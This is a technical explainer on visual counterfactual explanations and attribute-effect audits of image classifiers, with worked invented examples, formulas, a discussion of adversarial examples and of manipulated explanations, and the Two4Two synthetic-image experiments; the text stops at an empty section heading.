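# Visual counterfactual explanations and attribute-effect audits of image classifiers

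## Two questions to ask of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train the network on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. Researchers can't easily tell from millions of weights which features of a picture the network uses, so they often alter a picture, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. Generative models, which produce realistic synthetic images, now let them change one thing about a photograph and still have it look like a photograph.

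Two questions can be asked of a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". The first is about a single photograph, such as one of a clean-shaven man that the classifier labels "smiling", and asks what small change would move it into the other class. A computer can search for such a change, and the edited photograph is a visual counterfactual explanation if it is realistic, close to the original and in a different class. The second question is how a particular attribute, such as a beard, affects the classifier's output. This needs no search because the analyst picks the attribute in advance. In an attribute-effect audit, the analyst adds beards to a large set of faces and measures how the output changes.

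The search finds whatever change is smallest for one photograph, while the audit examines one attribute across a whole set of photographs. The two are easy to confuse because the search may well return a picture of the same man with a beard.

A smile classifier computes a score, $f(x)$, between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a class. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained such a classifier on celebrity portraits and set the threshold at 0.5. The images that score exactly at the threshold make up the decision boundary, and an edit that moves an image across it produces a flip. A small change in score can therefore produce a flip, as from 0.51 to 0.49, while a much larger one, as from 0.95 to 0.55, can leave the class unchanged.

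A spurious attribute is correlated with the label in the training data but should not determine it. If most of the bearded men in a training set look serious, a network can reduce its training error by treating a beard as evidence against a smile. Testing whether the network does this requires edited pictures, which are produced by a model called the generator.

### The search for a nearby flip

As a formula, the search looks for

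$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat y(x')$ is the class after thresholding, $y'$ is the target class, $d$ is a distance and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula. The classifier is fixed, but everything else in the formula has to be chosen.

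With two classes there is only one possible target, but with a thousand the analyst has to choose one, and turning a terrier into a wolf takes a different edit from turning it into a cat. The analyst can also require more than a change in the predicted class. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) continues the search until the target class reaches a probability that the user sets.

The classifier enters the formula only through the class condition. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) deliberately drops this condition because a search that follows a classifier also follows its shortcuts. The method instead learns how two sets of medical images differ and swaps only the differing factors, so the resulting edits describe the two groups of patients. Someone studying the classifier, however, needs to find those shortcuts.

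Many images can change the class, and the distance measure determines which one is chosen. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts any image that changes the class as a counterfactual in principle, and judges its quality by how close it is to the original. Common measures add up pixel differences, compare the two images' features in a separate vision network, or compare the codes from which a generator produced them. The smallest change is not always the most informative. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face already on the boundary between smiling and serious. A faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes can flip its class, but a viewer would learn more from one clear change to the mouth.

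Nobody can write down the full set of realistic images, $\mathcal{M}$, so the search uses a generator to approximate it. The choice of generator and training images therefore limits which edits the search can find. Without the requirement that the edited image be in $\mathcal{M}$, the nearest image that changes the classifier's prediction is usually an adversarial example, an input with slight and often invisible alterations that make the classifier err.

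Most programs do not solve the constrained problem directly. They minimise a sum, which Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write as

$$\lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f(x'), y') + d(x', x).$$

The first term shrinks as the output approaches the target, and the second grows as the image moves away from the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them and must also be chosen.

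### Where the formulation comes from

The search goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a paper about European data protection law. They wanted to give people useful information about an automated decision without describing the system's internals. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the values certain variables had and the other values that would have led to a different score, with all remaining variables held constant. Ideally, it changes as little as possible.

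To compute one, they turned training around. Training holds the data fixed and varies the weights; the search holds the weights fixed and varies the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is now a target score. In practice the program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the score is near enough to the target.

Their worked example doesn't use images, but it shows how much the result depends on $d$. A small network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam result and their race, with 0 as the average prediction. For one black student, with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam result of 28.0, it predicts −0.77. The search looks for changes to these inputs that would raise the prediction to 0. With plain squared distance, it returns a white student with a grade average of 5.3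 and an exam result of 28.9. With absolute differences, each divided by the typical spread of its variable, it returns a white student with the grade average still at 3.3 and an exam result of 33.5. Grade averages span a narrower range than exam results, so even a change that is large for a grade average adds little to the squared distance, and the search raised the average beyond anything a real transcript would show.

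In the same example, the search under the weighted distance changed the race of both black students in the sample and of none of the three white ones. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the search, conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision about that person depends on race, but that one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expected large-scale statistics to be more useful than explanations of individual decisions for assessing systematic bias, which is close to recommending the audit.

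Wachter and colleagues use the word "counterfactual" more loosely than researchers in causal inference do. In causal inference, the term presupposes a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and some background noise. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, describes the standard three-step method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl: infer the background factors from what actually happened, force the variable of interest to its new value, then recompute everything downstream of it. Wachter and colleagues skip these steps and treat the variables as independent. They call this assumption naive, but defend it by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to lay people.

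Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, illustrate the difference by adding a beard to a portrait of an elderly woman. A method that changes as few attributes as possible changes only the gender and the beard. Their causal model makes both changes and also increases baldness, because in the model being old and male leads to baldness.

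Which picture is better depends on the question. The causal version is more faithful for a question about people. But a classifier receives only pixels, and its response to an unlikely combination of attributes is as well defined as its response to a likely one. An analyst who wants the effect of the beard alone would rather the hair stayed the same. The causal question still partly remains, because someone has to decide what belongs to the attribute and what belongs to the rest of the image, such as whether an edit that ages a face should also turn the hair grey.

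Kladny and colleagues also prove that the search formula is a special case of what philosophers call a backtracking counterfactual, which fixes an outcome, leaves every mechanism intact and finds the smallest change in the starting conditions that would produce that outcome. To measure an attribute effect, the analyst works forwards, setting the attribute to a new value and observing the output.

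### The average attribute effect

Take a stated population of images, draw $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from it, and write $x_i^{a}$ for image $x_i$ with attribute $a$ edited and the rest held fixed. The average attribute effect is

$$\Delta_a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ f(x_i^{a}) - f(x_i) \right].$$

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define essentially this quantity as the expected output with the concept forced to be present, minus the expected output with it forced to be absent. If a picture already has a beard, the edit removes it and the difference is counted with its sign reversed. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. In medicine it is hard to estimate because each patient either takes the drug or does not, so the other outcome is never observed. A classifier can process both the original picture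 and the edited one, but the edited picture is hard to make.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea without that difficulty, using drawings of a single bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green, so colour was a strong spurious attribute. The researchers then recoloured each test bar without changing its position or width. Despite the correlation in the training set, the average effect of colour on the classifier was zero, because with enough training data the network had learned to ignore it. TCAV, a well-known method that scores concepts without intervening on the image, still gave colour its highest score, 1.0.

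An attribute's effect is defined for a particular population of images and a particular editing process. The effect of a beard measured on celebrity portraits, for example, might differ from its effect on passport photographs. Because the editing process is part of the definition, Goyal and colleagues attach the generative process as a subscript to their expectations.

Three other summaries of the same edited pairs are easy to mistake for $\Delta_a$. The mean absolute effect averages $|f(x_i^{a}) - f(x_i)|$, so that rises and falls no longer cancel. The flip rate from smiling to not smiling is the share of images in the smiling class that the edit moves out of it, and the flip rate in the other direction is the corresponding share of the not-smiling images. Denton and colleagues, who altered chosen attributes where others searched for influential changes, define all of these. They consider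 the absolute version less relevant to systematic bias. An invented case with four photographs and two classifiers shows how far the numbers can part company:

| | Scores before | Scores with beard | Average attribute effect | Mean absolute effect | Smiling to not smiling | Not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.95, 0.75, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
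| Classifier B | 0.95, 0.55, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.45, 0.55, 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The beard lowers every one of A's scores but never changes the predicted class. With B, it changes the predicted class for half the images, but its effect on the score has no consistent direction. Systematic reliance means an effect on the score that keeps its direction across the stated population. By that standard A relies on beards and B does not, even though someone looking only for class changes would notice only B's. The average effect alone can't quite establish systematic reliance, since a large effect on a few images can produce the same mean as a small effect on all of them, so one also has to look at the individual differences. *CEBaB* (2022), which deals with text classifiers, calls the difference for a single input the individual causal concept effect.

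### How the generator makes an edit

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image; Denton and colleagues used 128 numbers per face. The discriminator $D$ receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. In the basic version, which *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) explains at length, training solves

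$$\min_{G} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

so $D$ improves at telling the two apart while $G$ improves at making that impossible. After training, small moves in $z$ give small and mostly plausible changes in the face. A search can move $z$ until the class changes, and an audit can move it in a direction that stands for an attribute. Neither works directly on a real photograph, because a basic GAN has no way back from an image to its code. A further network, the encoder, has to estimate the code, and the face that $G$ rebuilds from the estimate only approximates the original. It is therefore safer to compare the edited image with the rebuilt one than with the photograph, or else errors of reconstruction will pass for effects of the edit.

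A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. During training, the program mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, the program begins with pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise and repeats. To edit a photograph, it adds noise only part of the way, enough to erase detail and keep the layout, and then removes it again. Oueslati and colleagues describe diffusion models as the standard choice by now, for their image quality and stable training, though He and Gori still built on a GAN in 2026.

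Left to itself, the denoising returns some plausible face. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered it towards a class with the gradient of a classifier, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the probability of that class fastest. Bayes' rule gives the reason it works:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

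The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which points towards realistic images, and the classifier supplies the other, which points towards class $y$. In the program this amounts to a correction of the predicted noise at every step,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

A multiplier on the correction sets its strength. The textbook account *Generative Models* (2026) notes that this kind of guidance makes the pictures sharper and less varied. Later image generators often use the method of *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which needs no separate classifier. But explaining a particular classifier requires using its gradient, or at least its outputs, at some point in the process.

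Guidance requires a classifier that works on noisy images, so engineers train one specially for image generation. The classifier under examination learned from clean photographs, and its gradient on a half-noised face may mean very little. Much of the later work tries to get around this problem. One can give the classifier a clean image by denoising fully at each step, which is slow, or by estimating the clean image in a single step, which is fast but crude.

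Zeng and colleagues refine the image repeatedly at one fixed noise level, using a network built to predict the clean image in one step. They report about three times the speed of the strongest earlier method, at comparable or better quality. At each refinement step, their program also finds the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive, keeps the largest connected patch of them, and restores the original photograph everywhere outside a softened border around that patch. This keeps the edits tidy, but the finished picture differs from the original in only one patch, even where the classifier responds to several.

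## Why one flip shows little about systematic reliance

A search returns one edited picture, but many other edits might also have changed the class. With an invented classifier small enough to work out by hand, we can compare the returned edit with everything else that affects the score.

### An invented classifier

Suppose a smile classifier computes the score

$$s = 4m - 0.3\,b + 0.3 \sum_{k=1}^{20} e_k h_k$$

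and labels a photograph "smiling" if $s$ is above 0 and "not smiling" otherwise. The score is a logit, which can take any value, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The mouth shape $m$ runs from −1, a deep frown, to 1, a broad smile, and the photographs cover that range evenly. The variable $b$ is 1 for a face with a beard and 0 for one without. Each $h_k$ describes one of 20 small background patches and is 0 for the patch as photographed, 1 for a lighter version and −1 for a darker one. The sign $e_k$ is +1 or −1 at random for each photograph, so lightening the same patch raises the score of some photographs and lowers it for others. Real networks can behave like this because the effect of a patch may depend on everything around it. At the start, all the faces are clean-shaven and all the patches are as photographed, so the mouth alone determines every class.

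Adding a beard to every face lowers each score by 0.3, so the average attribute effect is −0.3. Because the direction is the same in every image, the classifier relies on beards systematically. The class changes only where the original score was between 0 and 0.3, which corresponds to a mouth shape between 0 and 0.075. That interval is 0.075 out of a range of 2, so only 3.75% of the images change class.

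Next, suppose we remove the beards and lighten the first patch in every photograph. Half the scores rise by 0.3 and half fall by 0.3, so the average effect is 0. Of the photographs whose scores rise, 3.75% change from "not smiling" to "smiling", and 3.75% of the rest change the other way. The flip rate is again 3.75%, but this time there is no systematic reliance. Flips without a consistent direction also occur in measurements on Two4Two, a set of synthetic images with known attribute effects.

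A search can choose whether to lighten or darken each patch separately in each photograph, so every patch it changes can push the score 0.3 towards the boundary. The most extreme faces score 4 or −4, and 14 patches move the score by 4.2. The search therefore flips every image with at most 14 patches, and about seven on average, without changing the mouth. The mouth determined the class of every original photograph, and no patch has any average effect. But someone who looked through the results would see the same face against a different background each time, and might well conclude that the classifier judges smiles by the background.

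If the search may also edit the mouth, the result depends on how the distance measure weights each change, even when the classifier stays the same. Take a face with $m = 0.5$ and a score of 2, leaving the beard out of it. Seven patches, each adding 1 to the distance, lower the score by 2.1 for a total distance of 7. Moving the mouth by 0.5 also works. If the measure adds 10 per unit of mouth movement, the mouth edit has a distance of 5, which is smaller than that of the seven patches. At 20 per unit its distance is 10, which is larger. At 16 per unit, combining six patches with a mouth movement of 0.05 gives a distance of 6.8, which is smaller than that of either edit alone.

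### From one flip to a general claim

Even a search that finds an edit to flip every image doesn't establish systematic reliance, because there may be no single edit that has the same effect on all of them. With the invented classifier, every image has a patch that flips it, but no patch has the same effect on every image.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a mathematical version of the worry. They start from a set of functions that the classifier might be, and keep those that agree with its prediction on one input. They then keep only the functions for which the explanation also holds, and call the explanation informative if this last step leaves a less complex set:

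$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on $n$ points. If we know only that the classifier is differentiable, a counterfactual explanation is not informative. Intuitively, such a function can bend arbitrarily sharply, so its value at one point does not limit its values elsewhere. Counterfactuals are informative for Lipschitz functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate.

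Günther and colleagues study tabular data, but their result is also relevant to images. Their pessimistic theorem doesn't strictly apply to common neural networks, which are Lipschitz functions, meaning that their rate of change is bounded. However, the bound may be enormous, and then a flip is informative only about a tiny neighbourhood. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that mapping a decision boundary requires flips on many inputs.

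The second difficulty is that many different edits can flip the same prediction. For the face at $m = 0.5$, editing any seven of the 20 patches flips it, which gives 77,520 counterfactuals of equal size. A search may rarely return the beard, even though its effect is consistent. On a face that only just counts as smiling, adding a beard ties with 20 single-patch edits if each counts as one change, so a search that breaks ties at random picks the beard once in 21 times. On a face that only just counts as not smiling, the search never picks the beard, because adding one lowers the smile score further.

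The same seems true of real data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one credit applicant, and switching between them can bring any of the applicant's features into the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that even a single method can generate many counterfactuals for one person. Having many is helpful if the person sees them all, and Wachter and colleagues thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one, but it is less helpful if someone else chooses which one to show.

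Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a choice in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan, and five different edits would each get it approved. The edit that changes the fewest features raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The edit with the smallest Euclidean distance, after the features are rescaled to a common range, raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and adds one year to her age. The distances are 1.044 for the first edit and 1.025 for the second, so a small difference under a standard measure is enough to remove gender from the explanation.

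An outsider would have trouble noticing that a counterfactual search had been barred from changing sensitive features. Hinns and colleagues ran a popular counterfactual program, DiCE, on records of people's work and income, sometimes letting it change any feature and sometimes barring changes to sensitive ones such as sex and marital status. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted searches needed fewer changes on average, although one would expect them to need more. DiCE stops at the first flip it finds, so its random starting numbers can affect the number of changes more than the restriction does.

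An image's distance from the decision boundary also matters. In the invented set, 7.5% of the photographs are so close to the boundary that any one patch can flip them. An analyst choosing examples for a slide would favour these because a single small change gives them a new label, but they are also the images on which a flip requires the least effect. For a broad smile with a score of 4, the whole score comes from the mouth, but a search may still return 14 patches.

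Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a similar problem in lending. American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance suggests finding them by comparing the applicant with average applicants. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies the change that would most easily have reversed the decision. An applicant may therefore learn about a narrow shortfall that is easy to fix, but not about the feature that counted most heavily against her.

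Most edits also change several things at once. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two successful edits of a loan application that are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender. Changing gender doesn't affect the model's decision, but an applicant who sees only that version will think it does. For this reason, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual ideally change a single concept. Entanglement makes this hard with images, because a generator that adds a beard may also darken the skin or close the mouth.

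Undoing the changes one at a time shows which were needed for the flip. This would catch Freiesleben's irrelevant gender change, but it doesn't establish reliance. If seven patches flip the face at $m = 0.5$, undoing any one of them leaves a reduction of only 1.8 and restores the label "smiling". Each patch was therefore necessary to the flip, even though each has an average effect of 0.

The choice of generator can reverse the conclusion about a classifier. If the generator had learned only from portraits against a plain white wall, it might be unable to alter the patches, so the search would have to edit mouths and beards, and the same classifier would look sensible. A realistic image can also be unrepresentative. Bender and colleagues warn that a search confined to realistic images can still exploit small local quirks of the classifier that don't reflect how its output varies more widely,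 and they find that most existing methods have no protection against this.

### Are counterfactual explanations adversarial examples?

The patches resemble an adversarial attack, and researchers disagree about whether the two really differ. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they noted that attacks used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and that they produced images that could not occur in the real world.

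Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither the sparsity of an edit nor whether the image could occur in the world distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network err. That is the sparsest possible edit, yet it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also occur in the world, since they still work when printed and photographed. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the inputs mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people know what income is, whereas the redness of one pixel tells them nothing. On their view, explaining an image classifier requires finding meaningful quantities to vary, and they hoped to find them inside the network.

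Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. Searching for the nearest image that it labels differently might turn a handwritten 3 into a 9, but the new image really would be a 9, so this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that the model misclassifies. A counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly, but must be as close to the original as possible.

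This shows that the concepts differ, but it doesn't sort edits in the way an analyst of spurious attributes needs. Suppose adding a beard to a photograph of a smiling man changes the classifier's label from "smiling" to "not smiling". The new label is wrong because the man is still smiling, so the edited photograph meets Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. It is also the kind of evidence of a shortcut that the analyst is looking for, and discarding every misclassified image would discard it. Browne and Swift's criterion works better here because people can see and name a beard.

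The terminology remains unsettled. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which uses counterfactuals to train more robust models, explicitly departs from Freiesleben and treats counterfactuals with small enough changes as adversarial examples. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* instead filters out flips that do not carry over to a second network, trained separately to imitate the classifier. This should remove accidents peculiar to one set of weights but would keep flips caused by a shortcut both networks share, which is an advantage when looking for systematic reliance.

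Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. If a model's score is linear near the input, $f(x) = w^{\top}x + c$, the shortest edit that brings it to a target $s^{*}$ is

$$\delta = \frac{s^{*} - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w .$$

They show that, with suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' search and two well-known attacks all produce this edit, which changes every feature in proportion to its weight.

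For a single photograph, the invented classifier is linear, so the formula applies directly if partial beards and partial lightening are possible. At $m = 0.5$, the shortest edit moves the mouth by 0.447, adds 3.4% of a beard and lightens or darkens every patch by 3.4% of the full amount. The mouth accounts for 89% of the change in the classifier's score. With 200 patches instead of 20, the patches would together account for more than half, though each would change by less than 2%. Many invisible changes can add up to a flip when the input has enough dimensions, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels.

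This is one proposed explanation of adversarial examples. Freiesleben also describes a rival explanation, in which networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice. If the rival explanation is right, a flip caused by an invisible change in an audit may come from systematic reliance on a feature that nobody has named.

Using a generator does not separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that a counterfactual method and an attack have the same objective if both search a generator's latent codes and share the generator and encoder. They also compared how explanations and attacks ranked features in records about income, bail and credit. In two of the three data sets, methods of the same family had rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. Correlations across families were as low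 as 0.63. The study included no images, though the proof about generators doesn't depend on the kind of data. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) assume the connection between counterfactuals and attacks in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, and build image counterfactuals as attacks on the latent code. Realistic edits are easier to interpret, but the search can still return any of them that changes the classifier's prediction.

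### When the model's owner knows the search

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model's owner can also produce misleading results deliberately. In its scenario, an auditor runs a counterfactual search for two groups and compares how far, on average, each group is from a favourable decision. The owner trains a network to pass this test and, at the same time, optimises a small fixed change to the input that makes favourable decisions much easier for one group to reach.

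One network predicts whether an American community has a high rate of violent crime. The average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.68 for mostly black communities and 35.31 for the others, so the network looked fair. When the researchers added a particular small change to the other communities' records, the search found favourable predictions at an average distance of 1.76, about a twentieth of the original distance. The network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. With other search methods, and with a set of German credit records, the distance shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5.

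The trick works because these searches start from the original record, follow the slope of the objective and stop at the first local minimum they reach, even if a lower one is nearby. Training can shape the objective so that a search from the ordinary starting point ends at a distant minimum, while a search from the altered starting point ends at a close one.

Beyond the problem of multiple candidates, the manipulation shows that even averaging thousands of counterfactuals can mislead. The auditor's averages were misleading because they measured the classifier and the search together. An audit with a fixed edit involves no search that could get stuck in a local minimum, though an owner who knew the edits in advance could presumably train the classifier against them too.

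Slack and colleagues found partial defences. Starting the search from a randomly perturbed record cut the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated network's accuracy dropped to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features also helped, as did using a smaller network, with some loss of accuracy. All these experiments used tabular data with at most 99 searchable features. The attack weakened as the researchers removed features, so it may be stronger on images, which have many more.

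### What search is good for

A single flip is still evidence about the image that was edited. If an edit changes only the beard and the class changes, the classifier is sensitive to beards on that image, which disproves the claim that beards never matter to it. The original score also gives a minimum size for the effect. If the boundary is at 0 and the photograph scored 0.2 before the flip, changing the beard lowered the score by at least 0.2. This minimum is larger when the original score is farther from the boundary.

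A search that finds the nearest flip also proves that no smaller edit of any kind can change the class. Günther and colleagues call such a flip a strong counterfactual, whereas a weak one is any input with a different label. Practical programs produce weak counterfactuals because they search locally and cannot guarantee that nothing closer exists.

For some purposes, one image is enough. In a fictional example from Hinns and colleagues, a bank refuses Alice a loan that it would have given her if she had been a man. She doesn't need to know the average effect of gender on all applicants to have a complaint. The objections above are much weaker in cases like hers, so long as the bank shows her the right counterfactual.

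The best argument for search is that an audit can only test attributes somebody has thought of. An analyst who listed beards, glasses and hats would learn nothing about background patches. A search needs no list, so it can find an attribute nobody suspected, and the analyst can then edit that attribute in fresh images and measure its average effect. In the invented case, the beard would pass this test with an average effect of −0.3, and each patch would fail. The images have to be fresh because an attribute chosen for its large effect on one set tends to look weaker on another. This is a problem for systems such as StylEx, which select attributes by search and then average their effects. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because searches have missed shortcuts that researchers planted deliberately.

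Goldwasser and Hooker propose generalising directly from the search. They measure how much each counterfactual changes a set of named attributes, then combine these measurements over many images into scores for the features that drive the model overall. This addresses the small sample, but the search still selects which features to change. If one simply counted how often each feature changed in the patch-only search, every patch would appear in about 36% of the counterfactuals and the mouth in none.

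An average effect can also hide a strong influence, which a search can help to expose. Suppose one patch had a weight of 3 instead of 0.3, with its direction still random. Lightening it in every photograph would flip 37.5% of them, but its average effect would still be 0. An auditor who reported only that average would miss one of the strongest influences on the classifier, while a search would probably find it within a few images. The direction might also not be random. If lightening the patch raised the score for women and lowered it for men, the classifier would rely on the patch systematically within each group, and the average would be 0 only because the population had equal numbers of women and men.

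## Two4Two, where flips can be compared with known attribute effects

To compare flips with attribute effects in a trained network, a researcher needs edits that change one attribute and nothing else. Generators rarely produce such edits, but a program that draws each picture from a list of settings can do so exactly. *Two4Two* (2021) introduced a program of this kind, also called Two4Two, for experiments with human participants. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used it to plant biases in a set of training pictures. They then measured how each attribute changed the trained network's score and tested whether people could work out these effects from counterfactual images.

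### The block animals

Each picture shows one of two abstract animals, Peeky or Stretchy. Each animal is made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays extended and the other slides along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the position of the moving legs ranges from 0 to 0.52 for a Peeky and from 0.48 to 1 for a Stretchy. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely, so a network can only beat guessing there by using another attribute.

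The program also controls the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), the background colour, the animal's position in the picture and its posture (bending and three angles of rotation). Any of these can change while the rest stay fixed.

Sixt and colleagues biased two of the attributes, colour and block shape. Within the overlap, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, and away from it the colours gradually became random. Colour therefore helped to identify the animal where the legs did not. Animals with legs below 0.45 had mostly cubic blocks and those above 0.55 had mostly round ones, but in between the shape was random. Shape was therefore also correlated with the label, but it added nothing for a network that already used the legs correctly. The background, place and posture were unrelated to the class.

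### Equal flip rates, unequal effects

A network won't necessarily use a planted correlation, as Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars showed, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effects after training. Their network classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly. They made pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute and compared the network's scores for the two. The scores here are logits, which change sign at the decision boundary.

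| Attribute changed | Flip rate | Median absolute change in score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

The last column takes the place of the average attribute effect, which suits edits that all go the same way, such as adding a beard. Here the new value of an attribute may be higher or lower than the old one, so the signed changes would tend to cancel out even for the legs. Sixt and colleagues instead fitted a straight line. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the attribute on image $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the change in score, then

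$$\Delta_i \approx \beta\,\delta_i + c, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \beta\,\delta_i - c)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in score changes that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where a straight line does not help predict the change in score from the change in the attribute, to 1, where the line predicts it exactly.

Block shape and bending have nearly the same flip rate, with shape flipping only 28 more images in every 10,000. The typical change in score is slightly larger for bending. Shape ranks eighth of the ten measured attributes by median change, behind five that had nothing to do with the class. But $R^2$ is 0.307 for shape and 0.000 for bending. $R^2$ is also close to 0 for the background, which has a flip rate of 2.64%.

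If the changes in attribute and score both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of images on which the score moves in its usual direction is roughly $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{R^2})/\pi$. That gives about 92% for the legs, 83% for colour, 69% for shape, 52% for the background and 50% for bending. Bending an animal moves its score about as far as rounding its blocks does, but in a random direction.

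The flip rate can't show this because it doesn't measure direction. The same pattern appeared with the invented classifier's beard and background patches, but nobody designed this network to behave that way.

Shape is a borderline case of systematic reliance, and colour is a much clearer one. By the rough calculation, nearly a third of images go against the trend for shape, so the network tends to treat round blocks as a sign of one class but does so inconsistently.

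$R^2$ measures how regular an effect is, not how large, so an attribute that always moved the score by a trivial amount in the same direction could have an $R^2$ close to 1. The slope $\beta$ would give the size, but Sixt and colleagues don't report it. A straight-line fit can also miss curved effects. If bending the animal to either side lowered the score by the same amount, the effect would be perfectly regular, but $R^2$ would still be about 0. The zeros for bending and rotation are therefore stronger evidence against a one-way effect than against other regular effects.

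### Counterfactuals from an invertible network

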